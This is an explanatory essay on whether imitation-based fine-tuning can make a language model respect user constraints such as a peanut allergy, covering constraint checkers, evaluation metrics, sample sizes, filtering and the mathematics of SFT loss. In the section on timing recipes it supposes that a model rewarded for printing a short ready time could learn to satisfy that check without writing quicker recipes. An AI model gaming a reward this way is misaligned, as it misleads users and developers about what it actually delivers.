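# Can Imitation-Based Fine-Tuning Teach a Language Model to Meet User Goals and Constraints?

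## The claim that imitating recipes does not teach a model to respect an allergy

A language model is a program that takes the text so far and gives each of the tokens (words or parts of words) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and then train it further so that it answers requests instead of continuing them.

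The simplest form of this further training is imitation. A developer collects requests paired with good answers and adjusts the model to give the tokens of those answers a higher probability. Researchers call this supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes it as a common first stage in aligning a model's behaviour with what people want. Much of a chatbot's ordinary manner comes from this stage. It is less clear whether SFT also makes a model meet a particular user's requirements.

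Suppose someone asks a recipe bot for noodles without peanuts, because a child is allergic, and wants them ready in 20 minutes. The ban on peanuts is a hard constraint because no other merit of the recipe can make up for breaking it. A preference for cheap ingredients would be a soft constraint, which a recipe can meet to a degree and the cook may trade against taste or effort. The 20-minute limit could be either, depending on whether the cook can accept a later meal.

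Researchers often call the model a policy, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines as a probability distribution over possible answers to a given request. This definition makes a vague worry specific, because we can ask how much probability the policy gives to recipes with peanuts when the request is for peanut-free noodles.

There are two main alternatives to imitation. In learning from preferences, people or another model compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Training then makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and a person, a program or another model gives each one a numerical reward. Training then makes answers with a high reward more likely. According to Lambert, imitation (SFT) updates the model token by token, while training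 on human feedback works on the whole response and also shows the model what to avoid.

### A student project and its explanation

A final report from a 2025 Stanford course on reinforcement learning states the case against imitation unusually plainly. Three students wanted a recipe bot that would account for users' diets, the time they had and the ingredients on hand. They started from Qwen1.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is tiny by current standards. They fine-tuned it on 200 recipes and kept another 40 prompts for testing. They froze most of the model and trained only about 1.2 million added parameters, in six passes through the recipes. At 16 recipes per step, that comes to fewer than 80 updates.

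The training loss, which falls as the model gives the demonstrated tokens more probability, dropped by 88%. But only about 60% of the outputs had the right structure, a list of ingredients followed by instructions. The students counted 40% as "aligned" in content, and 7 of the 40 prompts (17.5%) produced no text.

Short prompts such as "15-Minute Stir Fry" mostly gave readable recipes, but problems arose when a prompt combined several requirements. For example, a request for a "gluten-free, no soy, low-carb pasta" sometimes produced a recipe with wheat noodles or soy sauce.

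The students saw these failures as a limit of SFT itself. They argued that SFT trains a model to predict the next token, not to satisfy the user's goal, so nothing in the training directly rewards leaving out an allergen or getting the cooking time right.

That explanation is older than the project and has better support elsewhere. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) also argued that when models learn to summarize by copying human summaries, the training objective does not distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. In a noodle recipe, writing "peanut oil" for "sesame oil" would be an important error, while writing "slice" for "chop" would be an unimportant one.

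Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, are harder to cite in support of this claim. They called next-token prediction "misaligned" with following a user's instructions, but they meant predicting web text before any fine-tuning. They used imitation as part of their solution. Human evaluators preferred the outputs of the version trained on demonstrations to those of the original model, GPT-3, and liked best the outputs of versions that were then trained on comparisons through RL.

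*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, a position paper by Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), takes the argument further. It defines the ideal policy as the one that is most useful to people within logical and safety constraints. It argues that fitting a set of demonstrations has a structurally different objective, and that more data alone will not close the gap. Its proposed remedy still uses demonstrations but gives some of their tokens more weight than others. So one can accept much of the students' diagnosis without concluding that imitation must be abandoned.

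Developers have tended not to rely on imitation alone. Qwen, the team that released the students' model, used preference training and RL to align that family of models with human preferences.

### Why the project does not prove the claim

The students may well be right about SFT, but their results cannot show it because the project doesn't test whether the same small model would have left out the soy sauce after a different kind of training. That comparison would require changing the training objective while keeping the model, recipes and test the same. The students describe an alternative, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and they sketch a score that would combine diet, time and ingredient availability. However, they report no DPO results, and the preference data they describe in any detail comes from a general collection of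 chat answers and an arithmetic game, neither of which contains recipes.

The 40% figure has two definitions. The account of the experiment defines it as a measure of how well the generated ingredients match the recipe's title, while the discussion of the results treats it as the share of recipes that fit the user's constraints, such as a diet or a time limit. The difference matters for allergies because a recipe for peanut noodles matches the title "Quick Noodles" but is unsafe for someone allergic to peanuts. If the figure measures the match with the title, the project has no figure for how often the model respected a constraint. If it is the share of recipes that met their constraints, then 16 successes in 40 are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 55%, by the usual 95% interval.

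The students also asked 30 people with varying cooking experience to rate some of the recipes on two scales, one for willingness to use the recipe and one for its clarity and appeal. Keen cooks gave an average of 3.6 for willingness and beginners 2.9, but a recipe can do well on both scales and still contain the allergen.

The demonstrations are a deeper problem. The 200 recipes came from RecipeNLG, a dataset that Bień and colleagues (2020) built for research on generating recipes. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for RecipeNLG*, it holds 2,231,142 recipes, each with a title, ingredients, directions, a link, a source and a list of the foods mentioned, but no field for diet, allergens or total time. The card's sample record, a recipe for "No-Bake Nut Cookies", contains pecans and mentions the half hour the cookies need to set only in the last line of the directions.

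A model trained on records like this one learns to put nuts in things called nut cookies, but it sees no examples of someone asking for cookies without nuts and getting them. The students could have added such requests, and in their introduction they describe the input as a title "plus constraint prompt". But in their summary they mention only titles, and they don't describe adding constraints to the training data. If they added none, the model failed at something nobody had shown it, and its failure would reflect the 200 recipes and tell us rather little about imitation.

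Even if the examples include constraints, 200 might be too few. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compares models trained on full sets of demonstrations with models trained on selected subsets. The models trained on full sets scored higher in all four settings on IFEval, a benchmark of requests whose requirements a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. Selection did help on tests of knowledge and answer quality. The paper interprets the results to mean that following instructions depends more on broad coverage than on the quality of the examples.

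The model's small size may also be a cause, but the evidence is mixed. Some very small models can follow a fair number of instructions. In *System X* (2026), Qwen3-0.6B, a newer model about the same size as the students', met every requirement in 55.5% of 200 IFEval prompts. A version trained further with a larger share of short, templated support replies managed only 45.0%. It passed 6 prompts that the original had failed, but failed 27 that the original had passed. Narrow fine-tuning can apparently weaken an ability the model already had. Something similar may have happened with the 200 recipes, but we can't check because the students give no score for their model before training.

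Other small models seem to barely react to unusual instructions. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) tests them with instructions that conflict with the ordinary task, so a model that complies should score low on the ordinary measure. Qwen3.5-0.8B answered 70.15% of one set of reading questions correctly under normal instructions and 68.99% under the conflicting ones. On a set of science questions, its score fell further, from 64.95% to 56.34%, but was still far higher than a compliant model's should be. A model like this might well ignore "no soy" whatever method its developers had used to train it.

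Imitation looks better with a larger model. *STAIF* (2026) reports that Tulu3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, scored 68.3% on IFEval after SFT alone, while the finished model, which also went through preference training and RL, scored 78.2%. That gap of about ten points matters, and it suggests that the later stages add something. But the SFT-only model still met every requirement in about two out of three prompts, which would be unlikely if imitation could not teach constraints at all.

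That is also limited evidence about allergies, because counting words is a different skill from knowing that ordinary soy sauce contains wheat or that satay sauce contains peanuts. A model that lacks such facts can break a dietary constraint even if its training rewards only obedience.

Finally, the failure that most impressed the students, a sharp drop in performance as constraints are added, also occurs in models trained with much more than imitation. Ouyang and colleagues saw it in their largest model, which had 175 billion parameters and had gone through both SFT and RL on human judgments. It did worse when an instruction contained several explicit constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. This was an early model and later ones do better, but the result suggests that putting wheat noodles in a gluten-free pasta is not a failure specific to SFT.

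### Three questions in one

The claim that "SFT does not teach a model to respect an allergy" can mean several things, and evidence for one may not support another.

Imitation might be able to teach a model a rule that applies to every request. For example, a school kitchen's recipe bot must never suggest a dish containing peanuts, even when the request doesn't mention them. The developer could remove every recipe with peanuts from the demonstrations and fine-tune the model to imitate the rest. But the model will have seen many recipes with peanuts in its earlier training, and it is uncertain whether the new recipes would override that habit reliably enough, including on requests unlike any in the demonstrations.

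This claim concerns whether imitation can teach a model to obey a constraint that differs with each request. A public recipe bot has to leave peanuts out for a family with an allergic child and include them for the next user, who wants satay. The model has to read the constraint and change the dish accordingly, so removing peanut recipes from the data would not help. The Stanford failures are examples of this problem. Replacing an allergen in an existing dish is another, and *Fine-tuning Language Models for Recipe Generation* (2025) treats it as a separate research question from which model writes the best recipes. A model that writes excellent recipes may still be poor at changing them on request.

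Imitation alone cannot guarantee that a model will respect an allergy, and a bot that leaves out the peanuts 99 times in 100 is not good enough for the parent of the allergic child. Ordinary language models give every token some probability, so a recipe with peanut oil remains possible unless something outside the model rules it out. This is also true after preference training and RL, so it is not an objection to imitation in particular. Testing does not remove the doubt either. Even if the students' model had broken no constraint in its 40 test prompts, its true failure rate could still have been 7%.

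## Turning a user's request into checks

Before comparing ways of training a model, researchers have to define success, which the Stanford students never did. That means turning the user's request into tests that a recipe can pass or fail. A program, model or person that applies such a test is called a checker. For the noodles, one checker must look for peanuts and another must estimate whether dinner will be ready in 20 minutes.

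### From the parent's goal to a list of constraints

The parent wants the child not to have an allergic reaction. "No peanuts" is a constraint that stands in for that goal, and a recipe can meet the constraint and still harm the child. If the bot replaces the peanut butter in the noodles with almond butter, the dish contains no peanuts, but some children with a peanut allergy also react to tree nuts such as almonds. The substitution table in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Recipe Generation* lists almond and cashew butter as replacements for peanuts, with a note to choose according to the person's allergies. A bot can follow that note only if someone has told it about the other allergies, so it should often ask about them first.

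Constraints can also come from someone other than the user. *ContextGuard* (2026) includes a test in which a recipe assistant's instructions ban peanuts and dairy and limit hands-on preparation to 15 minutes. The user asks for a no-bake peanut butter pie that takes under 5 minutes. The instructions require the assistant to refuse politely and offer something else, but a checker built only from the user's message would accept a recipe for the pie. The ban covers optional ingredients too, so a recipe with an optional peanut garnish would also break it.

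The developer then marks each constraint as hard or soft. Marking them all as hard can leave no acceptable answer. *Mixed Integer Goal Programming for Personalized Meal Optimization with User-Defined Serving Granularity* (2026) shows this in a related problem, choosing servings of food to hit several nutrition targets at once. When every target was a hard constraint, the program found no solution in 51.9% of the test cases.

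Averaging all the checks lets a recipe make up for breaking a hard constraint by meeting soft ones. Suppose a recipe earns one point each for being peanut-free, ready on time and cheap. A quick, cheap peanut satay then scores two points, the same as a quick, expensive dish without peanuts. The developer can instead discard every recipe that fails a hard constraint, then rank the rest by the soft constraints. With a strict time limit, the developer would discard a late recipe, but with a flexible limit they could rank it lower.

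### Looking for peanuts

The simplest peanut checker searches the recipe for certain words, and researchers still use this method. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) detects banned ingredients by matching text, ignoring capitalization. *Nutri-ATLAS* (2026), a system that recommends meals to patients, counts a recipe as safe when no ingredient matches the patient's allergen terms. This kind of search takes little computation and gives the same answer every time, but it can miss a banned ingredient or flag a recipe that doesn't contain one.

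A keyword search misses allergens that go by another name. Searching for "peanut" doesn't find satay sauce or groundnut oil. In one example from *Fine-tuning Language Models for Recipe Generation*, the prompt asked for cottage cheese waffles without milk, eggs or fish. Phi-2, the largest model in the study, responded with a breakfast bowl containing ricotta, parmesan and mayonnaise. The printed recipe doesn't contain the words "milk", "egg" or "fish", so a search for them would have found no violation.

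A keyword search also rejects harmless food. A search for "nut" would reject butternut squash, and a search for "peanut" would reject "peanut-free soy sauce". In *Substance over Style*, Hegel, Rao and colleagues (2020) used lists of forbidden ingredients to label about 1.25 million recipes by diet and recorded the errors. The method mistook "beefsteak tomato" for meat, "oyster crackers" for seafood and "egg replacer" for egg. It also missed brand names and the word "fillet" when it meant catfish.

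A program can also look for negations, but this creates new errors. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026), which also tests its method on recipes, marks an allergen as present if the ingredient list names it and no negation occurs within 80 characters of the first mention. If "no" counts as a negation, a rule like this could miss the peanut in a recipe that lists "no-salt stock, peanut butter".

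Replacing words automatically is even riskier. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Recipe Generation* also describes a program that looks up ingredients in a table of allergens and swaps in substitutes. In one recipe, it changed "unsalted butter" to "uncoconut yogurt (substitute for salt)ed butter". The program apparently found "salt" inside "unsalted" and replaced it with coconut yogurt. It left in the butter, which is an allergen for someone who can't have milk.

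A better checker needs a table of ingredients that contain peanut. The instructions in *ContextGuard* list several, including peanut flour, peanut oil and satay. Building a full table takes work because existing food databases are incomplete and a single answer from a language model is unreliable, as Izzard, Eshkiki and Caraffini (2026) point out in *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition*. They ask a model the same question several times and use the spread of its answers to judge how far to trust them. The work grows more slowly than the number of recipes, because later recipes add fewer new ingredients. Their projection, based on only 233 recipes, implies about 174 different ingredients in 100 recipes and about 950 in 5,000.

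Some entries in the table should read "unknown". For example, whether "stir-fry sauce" contains peanut depends on the brand. *Assessment of large language model chatbots for hemodialysis meal planning* found that between 20% and 70% of outputs, depending on the chatbot, named composite foods without properly describing them. When the constraint is hard, the checker should reject an unknown ingredient or make the bot specify it.

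A language model can also serve as the checker, and it will often recognize a dish such as satay without a table. *SafePlates* (Su, Xie et al., 2024), a student project at the University of Toronto, used GPT-4o to adapt recipes to people's diets and a validator to label the results "safe", "caution" or "invalid". The validator correctly labelled 44 of 52 test recipes (84.6%), including all 20 safe ones. It labelled 5 of the 19 invalid recipes "caution", and the system shows "caution" recipes to users with a warning. The paper's table also shows one "caution" recipe labelled "safe", although the text says that no "caution" or "invalid" recipe was.

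The overall score of 84.6% combines two kinds of error. The checker can pass a bad recipe (a miss) or reject a good one (a false alarm). A checker that rejects everything never passes a recipe containing peanuts, but it is useless. Venkataramanan, Luthra and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Ability of Large Language Models to Analyze Recipes for Diabetes*, tested models on 7,607 recipes and found most of them cautious about calling a recipe suitable. That bias is sensible for an allergy, but a parent who can't get any noodle recipe from the bot will look elsewhere, perhaps somewhere with no checker.

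The developer should test the checker on recipes that people have labelled carefully, including many awkward cases, such as satay, groundnut oil, an optional garnish and "peanut-free" soy sauce. The labels need checking too. When Hegel and colleagues asked five people to rate each recipe, agreement was only 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Careful testing matters because developers can also use a checker to filter training data or supply a reward, and its errors then spread to the model.

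Even a perfect ingredient table can't detect peanut that reaches the noodles from a dirty knife, so a checker also has to follow the cooking. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) built a program that carries out a cooking plan step by step in a simulated kitchen. If raw chicken touches a board, the program marks the board as contaminated, and then marks any lettuce chopped on it. They gave six models 100 cooking tasks. The program found at least one failure that did not stop the cooking but spoiled the result, such as contamination or a missing ingredient, in 56 of GPT-5.4's plans and 29 of Claude Opus 4.6's.

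The contamination in *SIMMER* is bacterial, so the program doesn't flag it if the cook heats the food afterwards. A version for allergies would have to drop that exception because heating doesn't make peanut safe. It still couldn't detect peanut left on the family's wok from last night's satay. The recipe can only include instructions to wash the wok and read the label on the soy sauce, and a checker can confirm that these instructions are present.

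### Timing the noodles

The time limit looks easier to check because recipes contain numbers. Suppose the noodle recipe has five steps:

| Step | Minutes | Starts at | Ends at | Needs the cook's hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boil the water | 8 | 0 | 8 | No |
| Chop the vegetables | 5 | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| Cook the noodles | 9 | 8 | 17 | No |
| Make the sauce | 6 | 8 | 14 | Yes |
| Combine | 1 | 17 | 18 | Yes |

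Dinner is ready after 18 minutes, because the cook chops while the water heats and makes the sauce while the noodles boil. A checker that adds up all the steps gets 29 minutes and wrongly rejects the recipe. To get the right total, it has to work out which steps depend on which others. Each step can start once everything it needs is ready, so the total is the time taken by the longest chain of dependent steps (8 + 9 + 1).

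The check also has to account for there being only one cook. If chopping took 14 minutes instead of 5, the longest chain of steps would still take 18 minutes, but the cook couldn't start the sauce until minute 14 and would finish the dish at minute 21.

Another shortcut is to read the time printed at the top of the recipe. This tests only whether the model wrote "Ready in 20 minutes", which it can write above a recipe that takes three hours. If a developer used this check as a reward, the model could also learn to satisfy it without writing quicker recipes.

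The developer also has to decide whether the user's 20 minutes means total time or hands-on time. The noodles take 18 minutes in total, 12 of them hands-on. The assistant in *ContextGuard* has a limit on hands-on time, which a dough that rises overnight could meet. For a hungry family, total time probably matters more, and the noodles leave only two minutes to spare. If a weak hob takes 11 minutes to boil the water, dinner will be late. A careful checker would therefore use cautious estimates and treat "cook until soft" as a step of unknown length.

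### Why similarity to a good recipe is a poor test

Researchers often score generated text by comparing it with a reference answer that a person wrote. Two common scores are BLEU and ROUGE. BLEU is based on the share of word sequences in the generated text that also occur in the reference, while ROUGE is usually based on the share of the reference that also occurs in the generated text.

Suppose the reference is "toss the noodles with sesame oil and serve". A model writes "toss the noodles with peanut oil and serve", which has seven of the eight words and scores 0.875 on the single-word version of ROUGE. Another model writes "mix sesame oil through the noodles, then eat", which is safe but has only four of the eight words and scores 0.5. The more dangerous sentence scores higher because each word counts the same.

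Perplexity, another common score, needs no reference. It measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a text of N tokens it is

exp( −(1/N) × the sum of log p(token | the tokens before it) ),

so if the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Lower values usually count as better. But peanuts are very probable in a satay, so a recipe that breaks the constraint can have a lower perplexity than one that respects it.

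This happened to Hegel and colleagues when they compared ways of adapting a recipe to a diet. Retrieving an existing recipe for the same dish gave the lowest perplexity (9.01) and the lowest share of ingredients that fitted the diet (93.4%). The method with the highest share, 99.9%, had a perplexity of 10.79. The gap in diet fit may partly reflect errors in the word lists, since the retrieved recipes had supposedly fitted the diet already. Either way, no one could have told from the perplexity which method respected the diet.

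*Fine-tuning Language Models for Recipe Generation* shows the same problem in models trained by imitation. The paper fine-tunes small models on Food.com recipes to write cooking instructions from a title and a list of ingredients. It then tests two ways of handling allergies: naming the allergens in the prompt, and using the lookup program described above. A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, rates the safety of the results from 1 to 5.

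Fine-tuning lowered the single-word ROUGE score of SmolLM-360M, the smallest of these models, from 0.13 to 0.11, but raised its safety score from 2.26 to 2.57 when the prompt named the allergens. The ROUGE and safety scores come from different prompts, so they aren't strictly comparable, but a developer choosing by ROUGE would have kept the version with the lower safety score.

Overlap scores suit recipes poorly, so the paper introduces its own measures. One of these, ingredient coverage, is the share of the listed ingredients that the instructions use. When the user has an allergy, this measure can give a higher score to a recipe that includes the allergens. The waffle prompt lists seven ingredients, including milk, eggs and cottage cheese, and a recipe that avoids all three can cover at most four of the seven, or 0.57. Phi-2's average coverage before fine-tuning fell from 0.59 on ordinary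 requests to 0.30 when the prompt named allergens. The longer prompt may have overwhelmed the model, as the paper suggests, but some of the drop could be due to the model leaving out allergens as asked.

The judge's scores are closer to what a parent needs to know, which is how many recipes contained the allergen, but they are still hard to use. The average scores ranged from 2.16 to 2.57 across both methods, and the study describes the two highest as promising. An average of 2.57 could mean that 39% of the recipes got full marks and the rest got the lowest mark, or that nearly all of them got a 2 or a 3.

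### How many recipes to test

The violation rate, the share of recipes that break a given constraint, is the direct answer to the parent's question. It has to be measured per recipe, not per ingredient. In tests by Hegel and colleagues, 99.6% of the ingredients produced by one of the better methods fitted the diet. The typical recipe in their collection has nine ingredients, so if the errors fell independently, about 3.5% of such recipes would contain at least one forbidden ingredient.

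The same arithmetic applies to requests with several constraints. If a model meets each of five constraints 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, it meets all five only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Failures are rarely independent, though. The figure would be 95% if they always occurred together, and 75% if no two ever did. The developer should therefore measure how often a recipe meets every constraint at once, and also report each hard constraint separately.

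A perfect result on a small test is weak evidence that a system meets a constraint. In *Nutri-ATLAS*, every patient with a peanut or gluten allergy received a recipe without the allergen, but there were only five patients in all. A system that served the allergen 45% of the time would still have a 5% chance of passing five such tests. When a test finds no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of trials. That is about 1% after 300 trials, and ruling out a rate of one in a thousand would take about 3,000.

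*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* uses the Wilson interval for violation rates because the usual formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For 0 violations in 300 trials, the usual formula gives a range of 0% to 0%, which implies no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval gives a range of 0% to about 1.3%.

All this assumes the trials resemble real use. Three hundred answers to one noodle request provide little evidence about how the model handles requests for curries or cakes. Comparing two models takes more trials than testing one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the violation rate from 2% to 1%, a developer needs about 2,300 requests per model.

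### What current models get wrong

In *The credibility of dietary advice formulated by ChatGPT* (2023), Niszczota and Rybicka found that ChatGPT's diets for people with food allergies were generally accurate but potentially harmful. They examined 56 meal plans, according to the review *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions*. The errors included almond milk in a nut-free diet, according to another review, *Large language models in clinical nutrition*.

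Newer models still make mistakes about restricted diets. The Celiac Disease Foundation's *Can AI Be Trusted for Celiac Disease Education* (2026) describes a test of three models, including Gemini 2.0, in which 13% to 24% of the answers about coeliac disease contained errors. The models did worse on practical matters, especially preventing gluten cross-contamination. However, the test evaluated answers to questions rather than recipes.

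A model can also have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants apply something the user mentioned in an earlier conversation. For example, someone with a tree-nut allergy asks for a macaron recipe, and macarons contain almond flour. GPT-5-mini applied the personal fact in 84% of 125 tasks when it was in the prompt, but the rate was no higher than 16% when a memory system had to find the fact among earlier conversations. These systems search for stored text that resembles the new request, and "tree-nut allergy" doesn't resemble "macaron". The tasks cover ten areas of life, so the figures aren't specific to allergies, but they suggest that a recipe bot should include the user's allergies in every prompt.

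Even that may not be enough if the prompt is long. In *RxEval* (2026), a test of prescribing, two Gemini models sometimes chose drugs that were on the patient's allergy list. Repeating the list at the end of the prompt corrected 117 of 137 such errors.

None of these studies measures how often a current model puts an allergen into a recipe after a user has asked it not to. A developer has to measure that for their own bot, using the checkers and sample sizes described above.

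### Blocking and rejecting at the time of use

Besides training the model, a developer who has a checker can reduce violations by using a program to block words as the model writes. Before the model picks each token, the program sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero and scales up the rest. This guarantees that the word "peanut" won't appear, as long as the program also handles words made of several tokens.

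But the block has the same weakness as a word search. After writing "for the satay sauce, stir in two tablespoons of", the bot can still continue with "groundnut paste". The block also prevents the bot from writing "check that your soy sauce is peanut-free".

A gentler method steers the model away from a word without banning it. *Assistive Recipe Editing through Critiquing* (Antognini, Faltings and colleagues, 2022) tested one such method, PPLM, on recipes from which a user wanted to remove an ingredient. PPLM succeeded in 92.3% of cases, compared with 91.1% for the same underlying model without steering when the researchers just deleted the ingredient from the ingredient list. Steering took about three minutes per recipe and often made the instructions incoherent. When the unsteered model failed, the deleted ingredient had presumably reappeared in the cooking steps, so a check for peanuts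 has to cover the steps as well as the list.

A simpler approach is to let the model finish and then throw away bad recipes. Antognini and colleagues suggest this for their system but still urge caution for people with severe allergies. In *SafePlates*, the program sends an invalid recipe back to GPT-4o with an explanation of what was wrong.

Suppose that 10% of a bot's recipes contain peanut despite the request, and that the checker misses 5% of these and raises no false alarms. Out of 1,000 recipes, 100 contain peanut, and the checker catches 95. It accepts the other 5 along with the 900 good ones, so 5 in 905, or 0.55%, of the accepted recipes contain peanut. In general, if v is the model's violation rate, m the share of violations that the checker misses and f the share of good recipes that it rejects, the rate among accepted recipes is

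vm / (vm + (1 − v)(1 − f)).

This takes little extra computation, because the bot writes only about 1.1 recipes for each one it accepts. Any training method should have to beat this baseline. To match it without a checker, training would have to cut the violation rate from 10% to 0.55%, a factor of 18. With the same checker, training that halved the model's violation rate would lower the rate among accepted recipes to 0.26%.

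Results for some requests can be much worse than the average. If a user asks for satay-style noodles without peanuts, perhaps 80% of the model's attempts will contain peanut. With the same checker, 17% of the accepted recipes would then contain peanut, and the bot would need about four attempts for each recipe it accepted. If the checker has no entry for satay, it will miss the same error every time, and more attempts won't help. For requests like this, the model itself has to get better at leaving out peanuts.

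## What next-token training rewards

A developer who uses imitation to make a model better at leaving out peanuts trains it to lower a single number, the SFT loss. The Stanford students cut this loss by 88%, but their model still included soy sauce in a no-soy pasta. To understand how, we need to know what the loss measures and how closely a model with a low loss matches its demonstrators.

### The loss and its minimum

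Take a request x and a demonstrated answer y. The policy π gives the whole answer a probability, which is the product of the probabilities it gives to the tokens in turn. The SFT loss is the negative logarithm of that product, so it is a sum with one term per token:

loss = −log π(y | x) = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A demonstrated token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1, 0.105 nats if the probability was 0.9, and 0.693 nats if it was 0.5. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over all the demonstrations, and the formula for that loss has no term for peanuts. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this rewards the likelihood of the reference answers rather than success at the task.

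Even so, minimizing this loss can produce a model that respects the allergy. Suppose the demonstrators, as a group, write answer y to request x with probability q(y | x). The expected loss then has two parts:

expected loss = H + K.

H, the entropy, is the average of −log q(y | x) over the demonstrators' answers. It reflects the variety in those answers, since some cooks write "chop" where others write "slice", and training can't change it. K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log [q(y | x) / π(y | x)] over the same answers. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the policy gives every answer the same probability as the demonstrators do. The policy with the lowest expected loss therefore copies the demonstrators' distribution.

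A model that copied its demonstrators perfectly would break each constraint exactly as often as they do. If 2% of their recipes for peanut-free requests contained peanut, so would 2% of the model's. If the demonstrations always complied, the model would too, provided it had unlimited demonstrations, was flexible enough to match them, and reached the minimum of the training loss.

This weakens the students' argument. SFT never directly rewards leaving out an allergen, as they said, but it doesn't follow that SFT can't teach a model to do so. Problems arise when a model fits its training data imperfectly, as every real model does.

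### A lower loss with more peanuts

Suppose a demonstrated recipe for peanut-free noodles is 200 tokens long, and one of those tokens, "sesame", names the oil. Model A gives a probability of 0.90 to each of the other 199 tokens and 0.50 to "sesame", with the remaining 0.50 going to "peanut". Model B gives 0.89 to each of the other 199 tokens and 0.99 to "sesame".

| | Loss on ordinary tokens | Loss on "sesame" | Total | Mean per token | Chance of writing "peanut" |
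|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20.97 | 0.69 | 21.66 | 0.108 | 50% |
| Model B | 23.19 | 0.01 | 23.20 | 0.116 | 1% |

A developer who picks the model with the lower loss will pick A, which writes "peanut" half the time. Perplexity rises with mean loss, so A also has the lower perplexity.

A's mistake does raise its loss, which is more than six times as high on "sesame" as on an ordinary token. But B's loss is 0.011 nats higher than A's on each of the 199 ordinary tokens, so A has the lower total loss. B would have had the lower total if the recipe had contained 61 or fewer ordinary tokens.

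The loss also doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among other words. A third model that gave 0.50 to "sesame" and 0.50 to "sunflower" would have the same loss on this recipe as A but would never write "peanut". The demonstration shows what one cook wrote, but not which alternatives would have been harmless.

The comparison between A and B assumes that every demonstrator would have written the same 200 tokens. Suppose instead that the cooks choose each ordinary token 90% of the time and one alternative otherwise. Model A then matches these frequencies exactly, while B's 0.89 is slightly too low, which adds about 0.0005 nats per token to its loss, or 0.10 per recipe. A still loses 0.69 nats on the oil, so B would have the lower average loss over many recipes. A model that makes a dangerous mistake can have the lower loss only if the other model makes enough real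 mistakes elsewhere. A small model trained on 200 recipes probably does.

In some tasks, the loss is a good guide to performance. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) trained a model to imitate an expert at making a simulated stick figure walk. As the loss on unseen demonstrations fell, the figure's score rose closely in step. But a wrong movement can easily make the figure stumble, while most wrong words in a recipe have nothing to do with the allergy.

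*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) warns that cross-entropy, another name for this loss, can be a poor predictor of a language model's later performance. It studies the training on large bodies of text that comes before fine-tuning, and recommends looking at coverage, the probability that a model gives to good answers. Coverage determines whether a developer can get good results by generating several answers and keeping the best.

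Model A's coverage is decent by this standard, because half of its recipes contain no peanut and the bot would need about two attempts for each good one. But the checker would have to catch the other half. If it misses 5% of violations and raises no false alarms, 4.8% of the recipes it accepts from A would contain peanut, compared with 0.05% of those from B.

### What the loss can guarantee

If the demonstrators never break the constraint, a policy close to them should rarely break it, and a short derivation shows how rarely.

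Let v be the policy's violation rate and K its divergence from the demonstrators, in nats per answer. Take the ratio π(y | x) / q(y | x) for each answer that the demonstrators might write, and average it with the weights q(y | x). The weights cancel the denominators, leaving the total probability that the policy gives to those answers. They all comply, so this total is at most 1 − v. The average of the logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of the average, and the average logarithm of the ratio is −K. Therefore

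−K ≤ log(1 − v), and so v ≤ 1 − exp(−K).

A divergence K of 0.01 nats would guarantee a violation rate below 1%. But K is summed over the whole answer. An excess loss of 0.01 nats per token, less than a tenth of model A's mean loss, gives K = 2 for a 200-token answer. The bound on the violation rate is then 86%, which is useless to the parent. To guarantee a rate below 1%, the excess would have to be about 0.00005 nats per token. The developer also can't read the excess directly from the loss, because the loss includes the unknown entropy H.

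The bound can't be tightened, because some policies reach it exactly. Suppose a policy copies the demonstrators perfectly except that it chooses sesame or peanut with equal probability. Its divergence is 0.69 nats, which gives a bound of 50%, and it breaks the constraint 50% of the time. Another policy might have a divergence of 2 nats, all of it from preferring "slice" to "chop", and never write "peanut". So we can't tell from the divergence alone whether a policy differs from the demonstrators in harmless or dangerous ways.

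Rearranging the formula shows that a violation rate of v adds at least −log(1 − v) to the loss. For a rate of 10%, this minimum is 0.105 nats per recipe, the same as model A loses on a single ordinary token. The loss penalizes omissions much more heavily. If the policy gives zero probability to a dish that the demonstrators sometimes write, the expected loss is infinite. A model that can't fit the data exactly therefore gets a lower loss by covering every kind of recipe in the demonstrations, even if some probability goes to recipes that no demonstrator would write. For an allergy, the parent would rather the model leave out some acceptable dishes than write an unsafe one.

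The average loss can also be low when the model fails on rare requests. Suppose 1% of requests ask for no peanuts, and the model puts peanuts in 80% of its answers to them. This can add as little as 1.6 nats to the loss on each of those requests, or 0.016 nats averaged over all requests. The developer should therefore measure the loss on no-peanut requests separately. The bound doesn't cover kinds of request that are missing from the demonstrations, so the developer has to test how far the training generalizes to them.

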